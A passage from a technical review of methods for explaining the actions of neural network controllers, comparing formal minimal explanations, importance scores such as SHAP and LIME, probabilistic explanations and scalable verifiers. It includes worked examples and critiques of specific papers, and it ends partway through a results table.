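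The exhaustive search results also suggest that the necessary explanations were small. The 18 movable obstacles can form 987 sets of one to three, and on ten of the 15 tracks the search averaged fewer than 987 simulations.

Yaacov and colleagues then used necessary explanations to repair the scenes. They devoted a third of a 400-simulation budget to finding explanations and the rest to moving only the obstacles those explanations contained. In LiteRacer, this always avoided the original crash. Moving obstacles at random did too, but the new method kept the repaired scenes closer to the originals. On one short, narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.48, compared with 1.07 for random changes and 0.74 for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past simulations which changes are likely to help. In MetaDrive, where random changes sometimes failed,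 the new method also had the highest success rate.

### How large a change should count

A necessary explanation and a contrastive set both show what could have changed the controller's actions, but a contrastive set allows any change to the freed features, however remote. A TurtleBot's lidar reading of 90 centimeters is contrastive whether the robot would turn the other way at 89 centimeters or only at 2, and an engineer would want to know which.

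The similarity ranking in temporal causality doesn't solve this problem. It compares which inputs changed and when, which covers every possible difference between yes/no inputs. Numerical inputs can also change by different amounts, so someone has to choose a measure of distance.

*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) adds a distance measure to actual causality. Obstacles in its model can move to any position or disappear. A set of changes counts as a cause only if no smaller change to the same variables, or to some of them, would also alter the outcome. The result therefore depends on the distance measure, and there is no obvious way to compare moving an obstacle 10 centimeters with turning the robot's starting direction by 5 degrees.

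### The case for sufficiency

Those who prefer sufficient sets can reply that a counterfactual covers too little because it describes only one altered scene. If removing obstacles 1 and 3 prevents a crash, it may no longer do so if obstacle 4 also moves. A sufficient set guarantees the result for every completion. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe extend the same guarantee to infinite traces. They see actual causality as suited to assigning blame, and sufficient sets to finding what must stay the same to reproduce a result.

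This is a strong objection to necessary explanations and contrastive sets, but it doesn't apply to temporal causes. Every trace in a temporal cause has the effect, so the cause also guarantees the effect. It doesn't guarantee that traces outside the cause lack the effect. In the worked example, a trace with y at the first step and no x is outside the cause but still produces e.

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe also look for the most general sufficient condition on the inputs. In the worked example, this is "y at the first step, or x at some step", the candidate that failed the minimality condition. It would be the same for every observed trace in which e appears, so it describes the system rather than explaining the particular run. The narrower cause, or a sufficient set taken from the run itself, is more useful to an engineer who wants to know why this run went as it did.

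They write that the duality between sufficient and contrastive explanations fails for reactive systems because the result depends on the system as well as on the effect being explained. That reason seems too broad. In a finite run with a deterministic system and freely chosen inputs, the system and the effect together form a single yes/no function of the inputs, so the usual proof applies. Infinite traces do pose a difficulty, because minimal sets may not exist. If x is always on and the effect requires it to be on infinitely often, any sufficient set of steps remains sufficient after one step is removed, so none is minimal.

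## Fourth view: approximate importance scores are enough

Researchers often explain neural controllers by computing importance scores, numbers that estimate how much each feature influenced an action. They rarely prove anything about the controllers.

The case for scores is mainly practical. A program can compute them by running the controller on many inputs and comparing the outputs. The time for one run grows linearly with the size of the network, while a verifier's time can grow exponentially, so the program can compute scores for controllers far too large to verify. It doesn't need the controller's weights or a hand-written transition relation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that needs only recorded states and actions. It fits a decision tree to them, and a language model then uses the tree to explain an action in words.

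Scores can also show that one sensor mattered more than another, or that one moment in a run mattered more than the rest, whereas an explanation set doesn't distinguish between its members.

### What LIME and SHAP compute

LIME makes many altered copies of the observed input, runs the controller on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores.

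SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a team's result among its members. If we reveal the observed feature values one at a time, each new value changes the probability of the observed action. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from revealing its value, taken over all possible orders.

For the three-feature controller at (1,1,1), suppose all eight inputs are equally likely. The probability of c1 is 5/8 before we reveal any features and 1 after we reveal all three. Averaged over the six orders in which we can reveal them, x3 accounts for 5/24 of the increase and x1 and x2 for 2/24 each. The top-ranked feature, x3, is also the minimum explanation. But the scores don't show that x3 is enough by itself, or that x1 and x2 are enough together.

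*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 13 papers that used SHAP to explain the actions of trained controllers and three that used LIME. The controllers' tasks include controlling traffic lights, responding to power-grid emergencies and heating buildings. SHAP and LIME scores explain one action at a time. As Baier and colleagues point out, they may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action contributes to the controller's long-term objective.

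### Scores for whole sequences

Of the more than 250 papers in the survey, Saulières counts only 13 that explain sequences, fewer than explain either single actions or a controller's overall behavior. Six compare the observed sequence with an alternative one, four pick out its most important elements, and three make the environment easier to understand. Although the survey covers work up to 2024, the list omits the 2023 papers by Bassan and colleagues and by Selvey and colleagues, so the true number is somewhat higher.

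One of the four papers on important elements introduced EDGE, a model that learns to predict the final reward of a run and marks the moments that mattered most for that reward. In the video game Pong, for example, it can highlight the moments that led to a lost point.

#### Which actions mattered

Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024), in *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates*, score actions by their effect on an outcome that the user chooses, such as winning a game. The importance of an action is:

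*P(outcome, if the controller takes this action) − average of P(outcome) over the other available actions*

Both terms cover a fixed number of future steps and assume that the controller makes its usual choices after the first action. If the chosen action leads to the outcome 70% of the time and its three alternatives do so 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, its importance is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

The number of possible futures can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so exact scores for a long run are usually infeasible to compute. The method therefore works backward in short windows. It finds the most important action in the last few steps, then takes some features of the state in which the controller chose that action and treats them as a new outcome. It then finds the action that contributed most to this intermediate outcome, and repeats the process back toward the start of the run.

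The researchers tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only 60% of the time. In a winning run of 12 actions, the last action scored highest in the first window, at 0.114. The method then replaced "win" with the intermediate outcome "be 13 cells from the start", and the tenth action scored highest in the second window, at 0.102. The next intermediate outcome fixed the agent's current position, its previous position and the position of a nearby hole. This was so specific that no action in the third window made it noticeably more likely, and every score was within about 0.001 of zero.

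The computation took two seconds, and similar examples with the game Connect4 and a team of drones took 10 and 13 seconds. Saulières and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate outcomes on Frozen Lake quickly became too specific to help explain the win. The method also requires the probability of every transition, which is more information than the relation T contains, so some scoring methods for sequences do need a model of the environment.

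#### Fitting a surrogate to the closed loop

A surrogate, such as LIME's linear model, is a simpler model that imitates the controller. It can match individual actions closely and still lead to a different run, because small errors affect the states that come next. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) addresses this by also fitting the surrogate to the system's behavior over time.

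The surrogate consists of if-then rules with overlapping conditions, such as "the angular velocity is positive and the angle is neutral". Each rule has its own linear formula, and the surrogate blends the results of the rules that apply. Averaging the coefficients gives an importance score for each feature.

Fitting the surrogate takes three stages. The first matches its actions to the controller's near a chosen starting state. The second adds samples from the whole state space, because the run will leave that neighborhood. The third runs the system from the same starting state, once with the controller and once with the surrogate, and reduces the difference between the two trajectories.

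The researchers tested each stage on a cart that balances a pendulum, using 50 starting states:

| Surrogate | Error in the force | Error in the angle over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the whole state space only | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| After stage 1 | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| After stage 2 | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| After stage 3 | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

The surrogate from stage 1 predicted the force about 20 times more accurately than the one fitted to the whole state space, but its trajectories were no closer to the real ones. This is a good reason to distrust a run's importance scores when they come from a surrogate fitted only to single decisions. The drawback of the third stage is that it requires the system's equations of motion.

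Yin and colleagues also compared their method with SHAP, LIME and MAPLE, another tool that fits simple local models. The controller was a graph neural network that steered a TurtleBot around three obstacles, and it was more complex than the controllers Bassan and colleagues explained. On four maps, the correlation between a feature's score and its estimated effect on the output was 0.61 to 0.67 for their method, 0.54 to 0.59 for SHAP and 0.45 to 0.52 for LIME. LIME's linear model explained only 24% to 29% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, compared with 74% to 80% for the fuzzy rules.

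These figures measure single decisions, so the evidence that closed-loop fitting improves trajectories comes from the pendulum. The TurtleBot scores covered just five summary features, including the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle, so they couldn't show that the robot had turned because of an obstacle farther away.

### Do the top-scoring features force the actions?

Bassan and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with their own explanations of GridWorld and TurtleBot runs. For each run, they used each tool to select as many features as the backward search had needed. A selection counted as valid if it included at least one feature from every contrastive set that the search had collected. The table shows the percentage of valid selections by the number of steps in the run.

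| Controller | Tool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | LIME | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GridWorld | SHAP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurtleBot | LIME | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| TurtleBot | SHAP | 23 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper presents this as compelling evidence for formal explanations. The results are striking, but the test is very hard to pass. An explanation must match the minimum size, so a single wrong feature makes it fail, and a tool that finds four of the five necessary features does no better than one that finds none. There are 56 ways to choose five of the eight features in a GridWorld state, and more than 7.6 million ways to choose five of the 64 in an eight-step run. If only one of the 56 choices is valid, random guessing succeeds about 2% of the time. SHAP did no better than that on GridWorld,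 but LIME's 15% and both TurtleBot results at one step are probably well above chance.

Neither tool is designed to find sufficient sets. A score measures one feature's influence, but sufficiency depends on how the chosen features work together. In GridWorld, for example, the target's coordinates can score highly at every step, so a set of limited size chosen by score can fill up with copies of the same information.

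The check can also reject correct explanations, because the backward search collects some sets that aren't contrastive for the run as a whole. For example, if SHAP scores each step of the three-feature controller's run through (1,1,1) and (1,0,1) separately, x3 gets 5/24 at step 1 and 10/24 at step 2, so a tool allowed one feature would choose x3 at step 2. That choice, (∅, {x3}), meets the definition for a whole run, but the check would reject it because it doesn't intersect ({x1,x3}, ∅), one of the collected sets. Some of the figures for longer runs may therefore be too low, but the single-step figures aren't affected.

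The test shows that a list of top-scoring features can't be treated as a guarantee, even for one decision. But an engineer can still use the scores to decide where to look first and to choose the order of greedy deletion. A more informative test would add features in order of their scores until the set became sufficient, then compare its size with that of the smallest sufficient set.

### Explanations that hold with high probability

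A middle position between scores and proofs requires only that the fixed features make the action very likely. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with an approved loan. A strict explanation might need six facts about the applicant, including citizenship and the age of the account. Income and debt-to-income ratio might be enough if the explanation is allowed to fail for 2% of the applicants who share those two facts.

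Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the general definition. A set E explains the decision N(v) with probability δ if:

*P(N(z) = N(v), given that z agrees with v on E) ≥ δ*

Here z is a random input from a chosen distribution. If every input is possible and δ is 1, this is the ordinary definition.

Lowering δ can make explanations much shorter, but adding features to the resulting probabilistic explanations can stop them from being explanations. This never happens with ordinary explanations, and greedy deletion relies on that. For example, the three-feature controller chooses c1 in state (1,0,1). With no features fixed, the probability of c1 is 5/8, but fixing x2 at 0 lowers it to 1/2.

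Suppose δ is 0.6 and greedy deletion tries the features in the order x1, x3, x2. It frees x1 but can't free x3, because fixing x2 alone gives a probability of 1/2. It then frees x2 and stops at {x3}, although it could now free x3 as well, since the empty set has a probability of 5/8. One pass is no longer enough, and even repeated passes can miss a smaller explanation that requires removing two features at once. Finding a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees, where finding an ordinary minimal explanation takes only polynomial time.

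Koriche and colleagues combine this approach with scores. Their explanation is a linear formula with at most k features that must exactly match the model's output for the observed input. In one example, a loan applicant is offered an 8% interest rate. A short credit history adds 11 percentage points and a low debt ratio subtracts 3. Koriche and colleagues prove that the explanation's error is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the formula's average error on sampled inputs, where σ controls how closely the samples cluster around the observed input. With five features, the factor is 32 when σ is 0 and about 1.9 when σ is 2. In their tests, these formulas had lower explanation errors than LIME's, but they explain single predictions rather than runs.

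Nobody seems to have computed a set of features that makes a controller repeat a whole sequence of actions with a stated probability. Saulières and colleagues come closest, but their intermediate outcomes are probabilistic explanations of why a state was promising, not of why the controller chose its actions. They also estimated each probability from only 10 samples. In the drone example, they set δ to 1, but a set of features that fails 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of passing all 10 samples.

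Larger samples would be easy to collect in a simulator for explanations that fix only features of the starting state. If the observed actions recur in all of 299 random runs with those features fixed, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, however large the network is. Features from later steps are harder, because the simulator would have to discard every run that didn't match them. Combining separate explanations of each step would also weaken the guarantee. If each of eight explanations fails in 5% of runs, the combined explanation can fail in up to 40%.

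## Can a later observation explain an earlier action?

In the three-feature controller's two-step run, x3 never changes, so the set (∅, {x3}) meets Bassan and colleagues' k-step definition, even though the controller chose its first action before step 2 could be observed. Selvey and colleagues' starting-state definition excludes this set. Neither paper discusses the difference, but short calculations from their formulas show its consequences.

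### The whole-run and forward-only readings

Under the whole-run reading of the definition, the k-step formula covers only complete histories. Fixing a value at a late step therefore rules out every history that doesn't lead to that value, including histories with a different first action.

Under a forward-only reading, the features fixed at a given step or earlier must force the action at that step:

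*for every i from 1 to k and all states z₁, …, zᵢ: if T(zⱼ, N(zⱼ), zⱼ₊₁) holds for every j from 1 to i−1, and zⱼ agrees with sⱼ on every feature in Eⱼ for every j from 1 to i, then N(zᵢ) = aᵢ.*

The forward-only test requires (E₁, …, Eᵢ) to explain the first i steps of the run, for every i. Any set that passes this test also passes the whole-run test, because cutting off a complete history after step i gives one of the shorter histories in the formula. The whole-run minimum is therefore never larger than the forward-only minimum.

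The two readings also have different contrastive sets. Under the forward-only reading, a set is contrastive if changing its features can alter some action aᵢ in a history that stops at step i, with no later steps required. In the example, the forward-only reading gives the three sets that the backward search collected, while the whole-run reading keeps only ({x3}, {x3}).

| Reading | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal explanations |
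|---|---|---|
| Whole-run | ({x3}, {x3}) | ({x3}, ∅) and (∅, {x3}) |
| Forward-only | ({x1,x3}, ∅), ({x2,x3}, ∅), ({x3}, {x3}) | ({x3}, ∅) and ({x1,x2}, {x3}) |

The explanations in each row are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets beside them. In the second row, x3 at step 1 hits all three sets. A hitting set without it needs x1 and x2 at step 1 to hit the first two sets, and x3 at step 2 to hit the third.

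Backward search and forward deletion omit later steps from their queries, so they follow the forward-only reading. Unrolling tests the published formula and follows the whole-run reading.

### The gap in the minimality proof

If forward deletion tries removing x3 first, it returns ({x1,x2}, {x3}). This explanation is minimal under the forward-only reading but not under the published formula, where x3 at step 2 is enough by itself.

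Bassan and colleagues argue that the result is always minimal because removing any feature would allow the action at that step to change. This is true if the history can end at that step. For example, without x1, the first state could be (0,1,0), and the controller would choose c2. But no state with x3 = 1 can follow (0,1,0), so this case never counts as a failure under the formula.

The problem goes back to the first lemma in the paper's appendix. According to the lemma, if (E₁, …, Eₖ) explains a run and some features are removed from Eᵢ, the first i−1 actions still can't change. The proof is by contradiction. If one of those actions did change, (E₁, …, Eᵢ₋₁) would not explain the first i−1 steps. But this doesn't contradict the lemma's assumption that the whole tuple explains the whole run, because the first part of an explanation need not explain the first part of the run.

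The set (∅, {x3}) is a counterexample to this lemma. It explains the run, but its first part, the empty set, doesn't explain step 1. Removing x3 from step 2 leaves nothing fixed, so the first action can change, as it does in the history (0,0,0), (0,0,0). The lemma behind forward deletion relies on this one, so it fails on the same example.

Both lemmas hold under the forward-only reading, where the missing assumption is part of the definition. Forward deletion starts with every feature fixed, which is a forward-only explanation, and the features left fixed after each deletion still form one. Its explanations are therefore correct under either reading, and only the claim that they are minimal has to change.

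Running greedy deletion again on the unrolled network, starting from the result of forward deletion, would give a minimal explanation under the published formula. In the example, this second pass would remove x1 and x2 and stop at (∅, {x3}). It needs one large query for each remaining feature, or about six for an average TurtleBot run, while unrolling from the start needs about 34.

### A set that explains any controller

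Under the whole-run reading, a later observation can determine earlier actions, which is a more serious problem than a gap in a proof. In GridWorld, the agent's coordinates run from 0.1 to 1, and each move changes one of them by 0.1. Suppose the agent moves right seven times, from 0.1 to 0.8, and we fix its horizontal coordinate at steps 1 and 8. Every history that matches both values must then consist of seven moves to the right, because no move adds more than 0.1.

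This argument does not depend on the network. The same two features force the same seven moves whether the controller is well trained, has random weights and happened to take this path, or ignores its coordinates. The features therefore describe the path but do not explain why the controller took it.

The run has no ninth state to constrain the eighth action, so the explanation of that action has to come from the controller. This explanation adds at most seven more features from step 8. The whole run therefore has an explanation with at most nine of its 64 features, and only the part about the last action depends on the network.

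Paths with bends have similar explanations. Each straight stretch needs two features, the changing coordinate at its start and at its end. A GridWorld run of k steps has k−1 moves, so its minimum explanation under the published formula has at most 2(k−1) + 7 = 2k + 5 features.

This limit is another reason to doubt the explanation sizes that Bassan and colleagues reported for unrolling in GridWorld. The largest of their minimum explanations had 32 features. Under the printed rules, only a 14-step run that changed direction after every move could need that many, and unrolling usually timed out on long runs. This makes it more likely that the unrolled queries left out some of the transition rules.

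The same shortcut works under TurtleBot's rules. Each right turn lowers the angle feature by 1/12, so if the angle is fixed before and after seven right turns, all seven actions must be right turns.

The rules can exclude alternatives even when an explanation fixes nothing at later steps. If the GridWorld agent is in the rightmost column and moves right, T contains no next state, so the whole-run formula ignores that history unless the move was the last one in the run. An explanation therefore doesn't have to rule out the controller moving off the grid at step 3.

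The printed TurtleBot rules describe only turns. Taken literally, they give no next state after a forward move, so an explanation of a series of turns has to rule out driving forward only at the last step. The forward-only reading avoids this because it tests each action before accounting for what could follow.

A solver can detect explanations that depend only on the environment by dropping the controller from the query, letting every action vary freely, and looking for a different sequence of actions that fits T and the fixed values. If none exists, the explanation contains no information about the controller. This query has no ReLU nodes, so it should be much easier to solve than the queries that produced the explanation.

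### What the stricter definitions give up

Under the forward-only reading, the features fixed at step 1 must be enough on their own to guarantee the first move. On the straight path, they must therefore include an explanation of why the controller moved right in that state, and fixing the coordinate at step 8 can't replace any feature in that explanation.

A forward-only explanation may need many more features than a whole-run explanation, and it is the wrong choice for some purposes. Suppose part of a robot's log is missing, and an investigator wants to prove which actions the robot took. A later observation is as useful as an earlier one for this, and a short whole-run explanation lists a few recorded values that are enough to prove it.

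The forward-only reading doesn't exclude every irrelevant feature, either. Suppose the three-feature controller's environment also has an indicator light, x4, which shows what x3 was one step earlier. The controller ignores the light. But if the light is on at step 2, x3 was 1 at step 1 and is still 1 at step 2, so ({x1,x2}, {x4}) is a minimal forward-only explanation. An intervention would show that x4 is irrelevant, because switching the light off by hand would change neither action.

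The starting-state definition excludes both the light at step 2 and the coordinate at step 8. Selvey and colleagues also assume that every state has an applicable action, so no alternative history is ruled out for lacking a next state. Their explanations therefore satisfy both readings of the k-step definition.

A starting-state explanation works only if the starting state contains everything that affects later actions. If a GridWorld agent first senses an obstacle halfway through a run and the obstacle affects its sixth action, fixing all eight features of the first state may not be enough to force that action. The run then has no starting-state explanation. A forward-only explanation can include the sensor reading from step 6, which helps to force the sixth action and possibly later ones. The forward-only reading is therefore the better default for controllers that receive new information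 during a run.

### Which alternatives should count

All of these definitions let the free features vary, but they don't specify whether every combination of values should be considered. The transition relation limits which states can follow one another, but it still allows a single state to combine values that never occur together. An explanation may therefore include some features only to rule out impossible situations.

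#### Possible states

The background knowledge that Yu and colleagues use for classifiers can exclude such combinations. With the rules written as φ, the condition becomes:

*for every input x: if x agrees with v on every feature in E, and φ(x) holds, then N(x) = c.*

Besides shortening explanations, the rules increased how often other tools' explanations were counted as correct, because they excluded many of the counterexamples. For neural networks with binary weights, an average of 59% of SHAP's explanations were correct without background knowledge, along with 8% of LIME's and 7% of those from Anchor, a tool that finds short if-then rules by sampling. With background knowledge, the figures were 95%, 48% and 70%.

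But background knowledge can also produce strange explanations, as in an example from Yu and colleagues. A classifier has three yes/no features, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. For the input (1,1,0), the only minimal explanation is {a,b}. Suppose we add a rule that whenever c is 0, both a and b are 1. Then {c} becomes an explanation, although c = 0 counts against the output, only because it reveals the values of a and b, just as x3 at step 2 reveals its value at step 1. The features have no order in time, so a forward-only rule can't exclude this explanation.

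Cooper and Amgoud propose a remedy based on coverage, the set of possible inputs that match an explanation. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same inputs and more. In the example, {c} covers only (1,1,0). With the rule in place, {a} is also an explanation, and it covers (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), so they discard {c}. Testing whether an explanation meets this coverage condition is harder than testing an ordinary explanation, because the first problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete and the second is co-NP-complete.

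However, coverage doesn't solve the problem for runs. The sets ({x3}, ∅) and (∅, {x3}) match the same 16 histories, so coverage gives no reason to prefer the earlier observation. On the straight path, it even favors the wrong explanation. The two endpoint coordinates match every permitted history in which the agent makes those seven moves from that column. Any other explanation of the moves that fixes the agent's column can match no other histories. If it matches fewer, the coverage test discards it and keeps the endpoints, even if the discarded explanation contains the target position and sensor readings that influenced the controller.

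Another procedure by Yu and colleagues is more useful here. It removes background rules one at a time and checks whether the explanation still holds, which identifies the rules the explanation depends on. Applied to T, it would show that (∅, {x3}) depends on the rule that x3 never changes. An engineer could then decide whether the explanation is about the controller or mostly about the environment.

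#### Realistic states

Some inputs are possible but too unusual to matter. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study explanations that ignore such inputs. They use a detector π, a second model that outputs 1 for inputs that resemble the expected data and 0 for all others. The definition is the same as the one with background knowledge, except that π(x) = 1 replaces φ(x).

Under mild conditions, explaining a model together with a detector is provably at least as hard as explaining the detector. This matters most when the model is simple. For a perceptron, such as the three-feature controller, a minimum explanation can be found in polynomial time, but adding a neural network as the detector makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

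A neural controller is already in that harder class, and a single larger network can combine it with the detector, so adding the detector does not make the worst case harder in theory. In practice, a run could still become much harder to explain. Forward deletion needs only one copy of the controller per query, but checking that every state is realistic would require a copy of the detector for each state in the query. Checking only the current state would take less computation and still be safe, though the explanations might be larger.

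Amir and colleagues acknowledge that a detector usually only approximates the intended set of inputs. If it rejects a state that can occur, the explanation no longer covers that state. A controller's actions also influence which states it encounters, so a detector trained on recorded runs may reject states only because that controller rarely reaches them. An engineer investigating a failure may need to include those states. Rules about what is physically possible are safer for this purpose, provided they are correct.

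#### Nearby states

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues let the free features vary only within a small distance of the observed input. This works for single decisions, but it can make whole-run explanations meaningless. GridWorld coordinates are multiples of 0.1, so a limit of 0.05 at every step would keep the agent on its observed sequence of cells. That sequence determines every action except the last, so under the whole-run reading the empty set would explain all of those actions for any controller. Applying the limit only to the starting state avoids this, because later states can then differ as much as the controller's actions and the environment allow.

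## Can exact explanations be computed for larger controllers?

The time a deletion search takes is roughly the number of queries multiplied by the time per query. More neurons make each query harder, and more features or steps add queries. Forward deletion took almost 13 minutes on average for TurtleBot runs, which have at most 72 features. A controller that takes camera images of 32 by 32 pixels as input would have 8,192 features over eight steps.

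Since 2023, researchers have reduced both computational demands for single decisions, and separate work on verifying feedback loops has made some questions about whole runs much faster to answer. Nobody seems to have combined the two lines of work. Searches for 2025 and 2026 papers that explain whole runs of larger controllers found none.

### Faster verifiers

Bassan and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments with Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors. The fastest verifiers now run on graphics processors (GPUs) and combine two techniques. The first, bound propagation, passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to compute limits that the outputs can't exceed. This is quick, but the limits are usually wider than the true range. If they are too wide to settle the query, the second technique, branch and bound, splits the query into cases, such as one where a ReLU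 node is on and one where it is off, and computes tighter limits for each.

α,β-CROWN, which works this way, won the 2026 edition of an annual competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools, and the top eight all ran on GPU machines. They also describe a problem that affects explanations. Many verifiers reason as if arithmetic were exact, but a running network rounds its numbers. If two actions have almost the same score, a proof that one always wins may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

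### Explaining a smaller network first

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues shrink the network so that each query takes less computation. They merge neurons that behave alike on the inputs in question and replace them with a range that covers all their possible outputs. The smaller network gives each class a range of scores that always contains the original network's score. If the observed class scores highest even in the worst case on the smaller network, it also scores highest on the original.

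Their example has three inputs between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and two classes. The observed input is (0,1,1), and class 2 wins.

| Fixed inputs | Network | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Proves an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second, third | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| second, third | all three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| third | original | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |
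| third | all three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no, the ranges overlap |
| third | two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

The third input is enough by itself, but this can't be proved using the smallest network. Separating one neuron from the other two makes the proof possible.

The full algorithm is greedy deletion with a series of networks:

1. Try to free a feature on a network with 10% of the original neurons. If the observed class still wins, the feature stays free.
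2. Otherwise, run the counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature has to stay fixed.
3. If the class doesn't change, the merging caused the counterexample. Enlarge the network by another 10% of the original neurons and try again, up to the full network.

If the algorithm runs to the end, it returns the same minimal explanation as ordinary deletion in the same order. If it stops early, the explanation is correct but may be larger than necessary. The proof of minimality assumes that the verifier can settle every query about the full network. The experiments used CORA, which also computes outer limits, so some pixels probably stayed fixed only because those limits were too wide.

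Bassan and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The last two columns show the explanation size when both methods had to stop after 100 seconds on MNIST, 1,000 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 seconds on GTSRB.

| Images | Pixels | Time, ordinary deletion | Time, with merging | Size at the limit, ordinary | Size at the limit, with merging |
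|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The MNIST network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, far more than a TurtleBot controller has, but explaining one traffic sign took almost three hours. With merging, each query takes less computation, but the number of queries doesn't fall, and enlarging the network adds another query each time.

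### Freeing many features at once

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) instead reduce the number of queries. They compare their method with VeriX+, which they consider the best earlier tool for explaining neural networks. VeriX+ uses Marabou and a binary search that tests features in chunks, but its results still depend on the order in which it tests the features.

Features that can each be freed alone can't always be freed together. In the three-feature controller at (1,1,1), for example, x1 and x3 can be freed separately but not together. A set of features is safe to free there if it can lower the total by at most 2, because a drop of that size doesn't change the action.

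FAME extends this idea to networks with hidden layers. It uses bound propagation to find a linear function that never underestimates how close a rival class i comes to beating the observed class c:

*f_i(x) − f_c(x) ≤ W_i·x + w_i, for every allowed input x*

Here f_i and f_c are the two scores. If the right-hand side is −B_i on the observed input, then B_i is the budget for that rival. Freeing feature j can raise the right-hand side by at most some amount c_ij. FAME can free a whole set A at once if:

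*the sum of c_ij over all j in A is at most B_i, for every rival i*

In an example from the paper, the budgets for two rival classes are 10 and 20.

| Feature | Cost against budget 10 | Cost against budget 20 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME starts with feature 3, whose largest share is the smallest. Adding feature 1 brings the totals to 5 and 11. Adding feature 2 as well would bring the first total to 12, which is over the budget, so feature 2 stays fixed.

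The linear function is often too loose to be useful when every pixel can change. FAME therefore starts with inputs in which at most m pixels differ from the observed image and frees a batch of up to m pixels. It then computes new bounds for inputs in which the freed pixels and a limited number of others can change, and repeats the process. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time.

The resulting explanation is always correct, but it is minimal only with respect to these bounds. An exact verifier might free more pixels, so Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a final pass with VeriX+.

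| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

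FAME was between 1.6 and 25 times faster than VeriX+, and its explanations were smaller on three of the four networks. This is possible even though only VeriX+ guarantees minimality, because the two searches end at different explanations. On the fully connected GTSRB network, FAME's explanations were larger, so the paper's claim of consistent gains in size isn't quite right. Losing exact minimality made little difference here, since the final pass removed fewer than nine pixels on average from any network's explanations. On one network, it ran for over two minutes and removed none.

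These networks have many inputs but few neurons. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of 10 neurons, fewer than a TurtleBot controller has. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on the larger test network, ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 classifier with five convolutional layers. A single round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took an average of 32 minutes per image. The complete method adds a step that can only free more pixels, yet the paper reports a lower average for it, 241, perhaps because that average covers more images. By either figure, more than half of the image stayed fixed, and without an exact verifier nobody can say how many of those pixels had to be.

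A bigger obstacle to applying these results to controllers is that both papers let the freed pixels change only slightly, by at most 5% of their range in FAME's MNIST tests and by 1% or less in the others. In a TurtleBot explanation, a freed lidar reading can take any value in its domain. As the allowed change grows, bounds widen and fewer neurons behave similarly enough to merge. The same methods could therefore be much slower, or leave many more features fixed, on a controller of the same size.

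### Verifying the whole loop

Verifying a feedback loop means checking whether every run from a given set of starting states avoids danger or reaches a goal. Like a query about an explanation, this check involves repeated calls to the controller and rules for how the state changes.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adapts the techniques of the fastest single-network verifiers to this problem. Its tool, CLIPPER, joins the controller and the equations of motion into one graph that covers the whole run, and puts linear bounds on both. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the range of a state variable at any step or the input range of a neuron. Earlier tools of this type, such as OvertPoly, encode the loop as a mixed-integer program.

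The table shows some of their results. The controller sizes come from the competition that supplied the problems. A dash means the tool reached no conclusion.

| Problem | Hidden layers | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
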